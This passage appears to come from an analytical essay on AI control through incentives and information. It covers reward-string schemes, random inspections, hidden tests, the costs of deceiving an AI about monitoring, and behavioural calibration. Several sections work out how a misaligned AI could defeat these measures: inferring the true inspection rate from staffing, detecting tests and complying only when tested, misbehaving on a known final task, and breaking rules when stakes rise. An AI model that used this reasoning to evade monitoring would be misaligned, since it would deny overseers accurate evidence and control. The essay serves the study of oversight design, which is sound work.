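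Bostrom also suggests rewarding the AI with secret strings of numbers that it values for their own sake, a scheme quoted in the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summary of his book. The first string gives the AI 99 percent of its maximum utility, the second gives it 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. The AI is supposed to cooperate if misbehaving always carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string and cooperating always carries a risk of less than 1 percent.

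The scheme gives the AI only a narrow incentive to cooperate. If the utility still available is 1, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone. Misbehaving is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 from that token plus 0.01 from all later ones, or 0.9802. The AI therefore cooperates if it also expects cooperation to bring at least a hundredth of the later tokens' value. This requirement is modest, but the AI must still distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk, and a model that states its beliefs in steps of 0.05 may not do that. Bostrom himself doubts the scheme, partly because the AI may come to distrust the people who reward it or worry that someone else will replace them.

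### What a lie costs later

The inspection messages and the hidden tests don't require the designer to say anything false. He can announce that some runs are tests without saying which. But a designer who watches 10 percent of runs might be tempted to tell the AI in every run that he is watching.

Suppose the AI believes him and complies until something exposes the lie, then ignores every warning. If the chance of exposure is 1 percent per run, he can expect about 100 of 1,000 runs to go well. With a Bayesian AI, the honest scheme would get 500. Lying does better only if the chance of exposure is below about 0.16 percent per run, and even then the AI will ignore his true warnings once it finds out.

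A language model that starts over in each conversation can't remember the lie, but it may notice a contradiction within a conversation, and later models may read about the practice in their training text. Casper adds that deceiving an AI about its copies could lead it to unpredictable conclusions, because it would be reasoning from a false premise. For instance, an AI told that somebody reads every message might take a missed violation as a sign that the developer approves of it.

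The loss of trust would also weaken schemes that rely on the developer's promises. An AI has no reason to choose honestly from a menu of contracts if it expects the developer to ignore the contract afterwards. A developer who may need an AI to trust them about something important should therefore be reluctant to deceive it about inspections.

### Whether more capable systems will fit the theory better

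One side of the main dispute expects these schemes to work better as AI improves. Bergemann and colleagues think the pressure to make AI systems economically valuable will make their choices more coherent, so that a designer can treat them as maximizing some utility. Tests by Shao and colleagues support part of this view. The two strongest models combined related reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, while weaker ones double counted. An AI that updates as the strongest models did would reach 0.21 in the inspection game and comply.

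The other side replies that these schemes assume not only accurate updating but also that the AI accepts the designer's prior, which a capable AI may not do. Suppose a company announces that its staff review a quarter of the AI's one million daily actions. If the AI knows that the company employs 50 reviewers and that each can check 500 actions a day, it can work out that they can check only 25,000, so it should put the probability of review at 2.5 percent.

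The AI may also doubt the designer's commitment. Chen and colleagues show that when the AI remembers its earlier tests, a designer who commits to a random number of tests can still screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly, because the AI never knows whether the next task is real. Without that commitment, the tests are useless. A misaligned AI will certainly misbehave in the last possible task, which it knows is real. By then the designer has learned nothing from the AI's good behavior, so he either refuses to deploy it or deploys it blindly. If he can hide which tasks are real, he can still screen without commitment, but he can't use the tests to make a misaligned AI behave well enough to be worth deploying, because an AI that expected him to deploy it anyway would have no reason to behave.

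Lin and colleagues showed that a receiver that understands a scheme can gain by refusing it until the sender offers a better one. A receiver that models the sender may also learn from his choice of scheme. For example, it could infer from an elaborate warning about inspections that he can't carry out many.

Better updating can make a scheme fail. If the cue in the inspection game had a likelihood ratio of 0.7, a Bayesian AI would lower its probability of inspection from 0.25 to 0.19 and break the rule, while an AI that missed the cue would stay at 0.25 and comply. More capable systems will probably notice more cues that the designer didn't intend to send.

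Casper questions whether capability brings coherence. He argues that a highly successful system could keep stable weaknesses in its reasoning about unusual situations, because those weaknesses rarely hurt its performance in ordinary use. If he is right, success on ordinary tasks doesn't show how an AI will reason about simulations or copies of itself.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The first is probably right that a designer will be able to predict a strong model's updates when he controls the evidence and states the probabilities. That helps with cooperative uses, such as giving a model reports to weigh. The objections about priors and commitment matter more for an AI that would gain by breaking a rule, because as it gets better at using the evidence he provides, it also gets better at finding other evidence. The designer's scheme may then fail because it is based on the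 wrong information, even if the theory describes the AI well.

### Calibrating on behavior instead

A designer can reply that he doesn't need the AI to be Bayesian, because he can measure how often it complies and leave a margin for error, as the prosecutor could with convictions. The measured rate would already reflect double counting, odd priors and any other consistent habit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) takes a similar approach to free text, where exact Bayesian updating is intractable. It maximizes the information that a particular class of models can use, instead of trying to persuade an ideal reasoner.

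Such testing is a good answer to errors in updating, but only if real use resembles the tests. If an AI complies in all of 1,000 tests, and those tests are a random sample of real tasks, the designer can be 95 percent confident that it breaks the rule in at most 0.3 percent of real tasks. That allows up to about 30 violations in the 10,000 uses that Kovařík and colleagues imagine. The 0.3 percent limit doesn't apply if the AI can recognize the tests, because it may then comply only when tested.

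Higher stakes can invalidate the measurements even if the AI can't recognize a test. If breaking the rule gains g when nobody is watching and still costs 4 when somebody is, the AI complies at a probability of at least

g/(g + 4)

At g = 1 the required probability is 0.2, so an AI that believes the probability is 0.25 passes every test. If a real opportunity is worth 16, the required probability rises to 0.8 and the same AI breaks the rule, even though its prior, update rule and preferences haven't changed. A tester could offer an apparent gain of 16, but he may be unable to make an offer with very large stakes believable. Success in small tests would then be weak evidence that the AI will follow the rule when the stakes are very large, which is when he most wants to prevent a violation.

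A new model raises the same difficulty, since it may respond to different cues or have different goals. The designer can measure again and correct the scheme after a few failures. But if a single failure would be disastrous, he has to limit what the AI can do, so that the outcome doesn't depend on what it believes.
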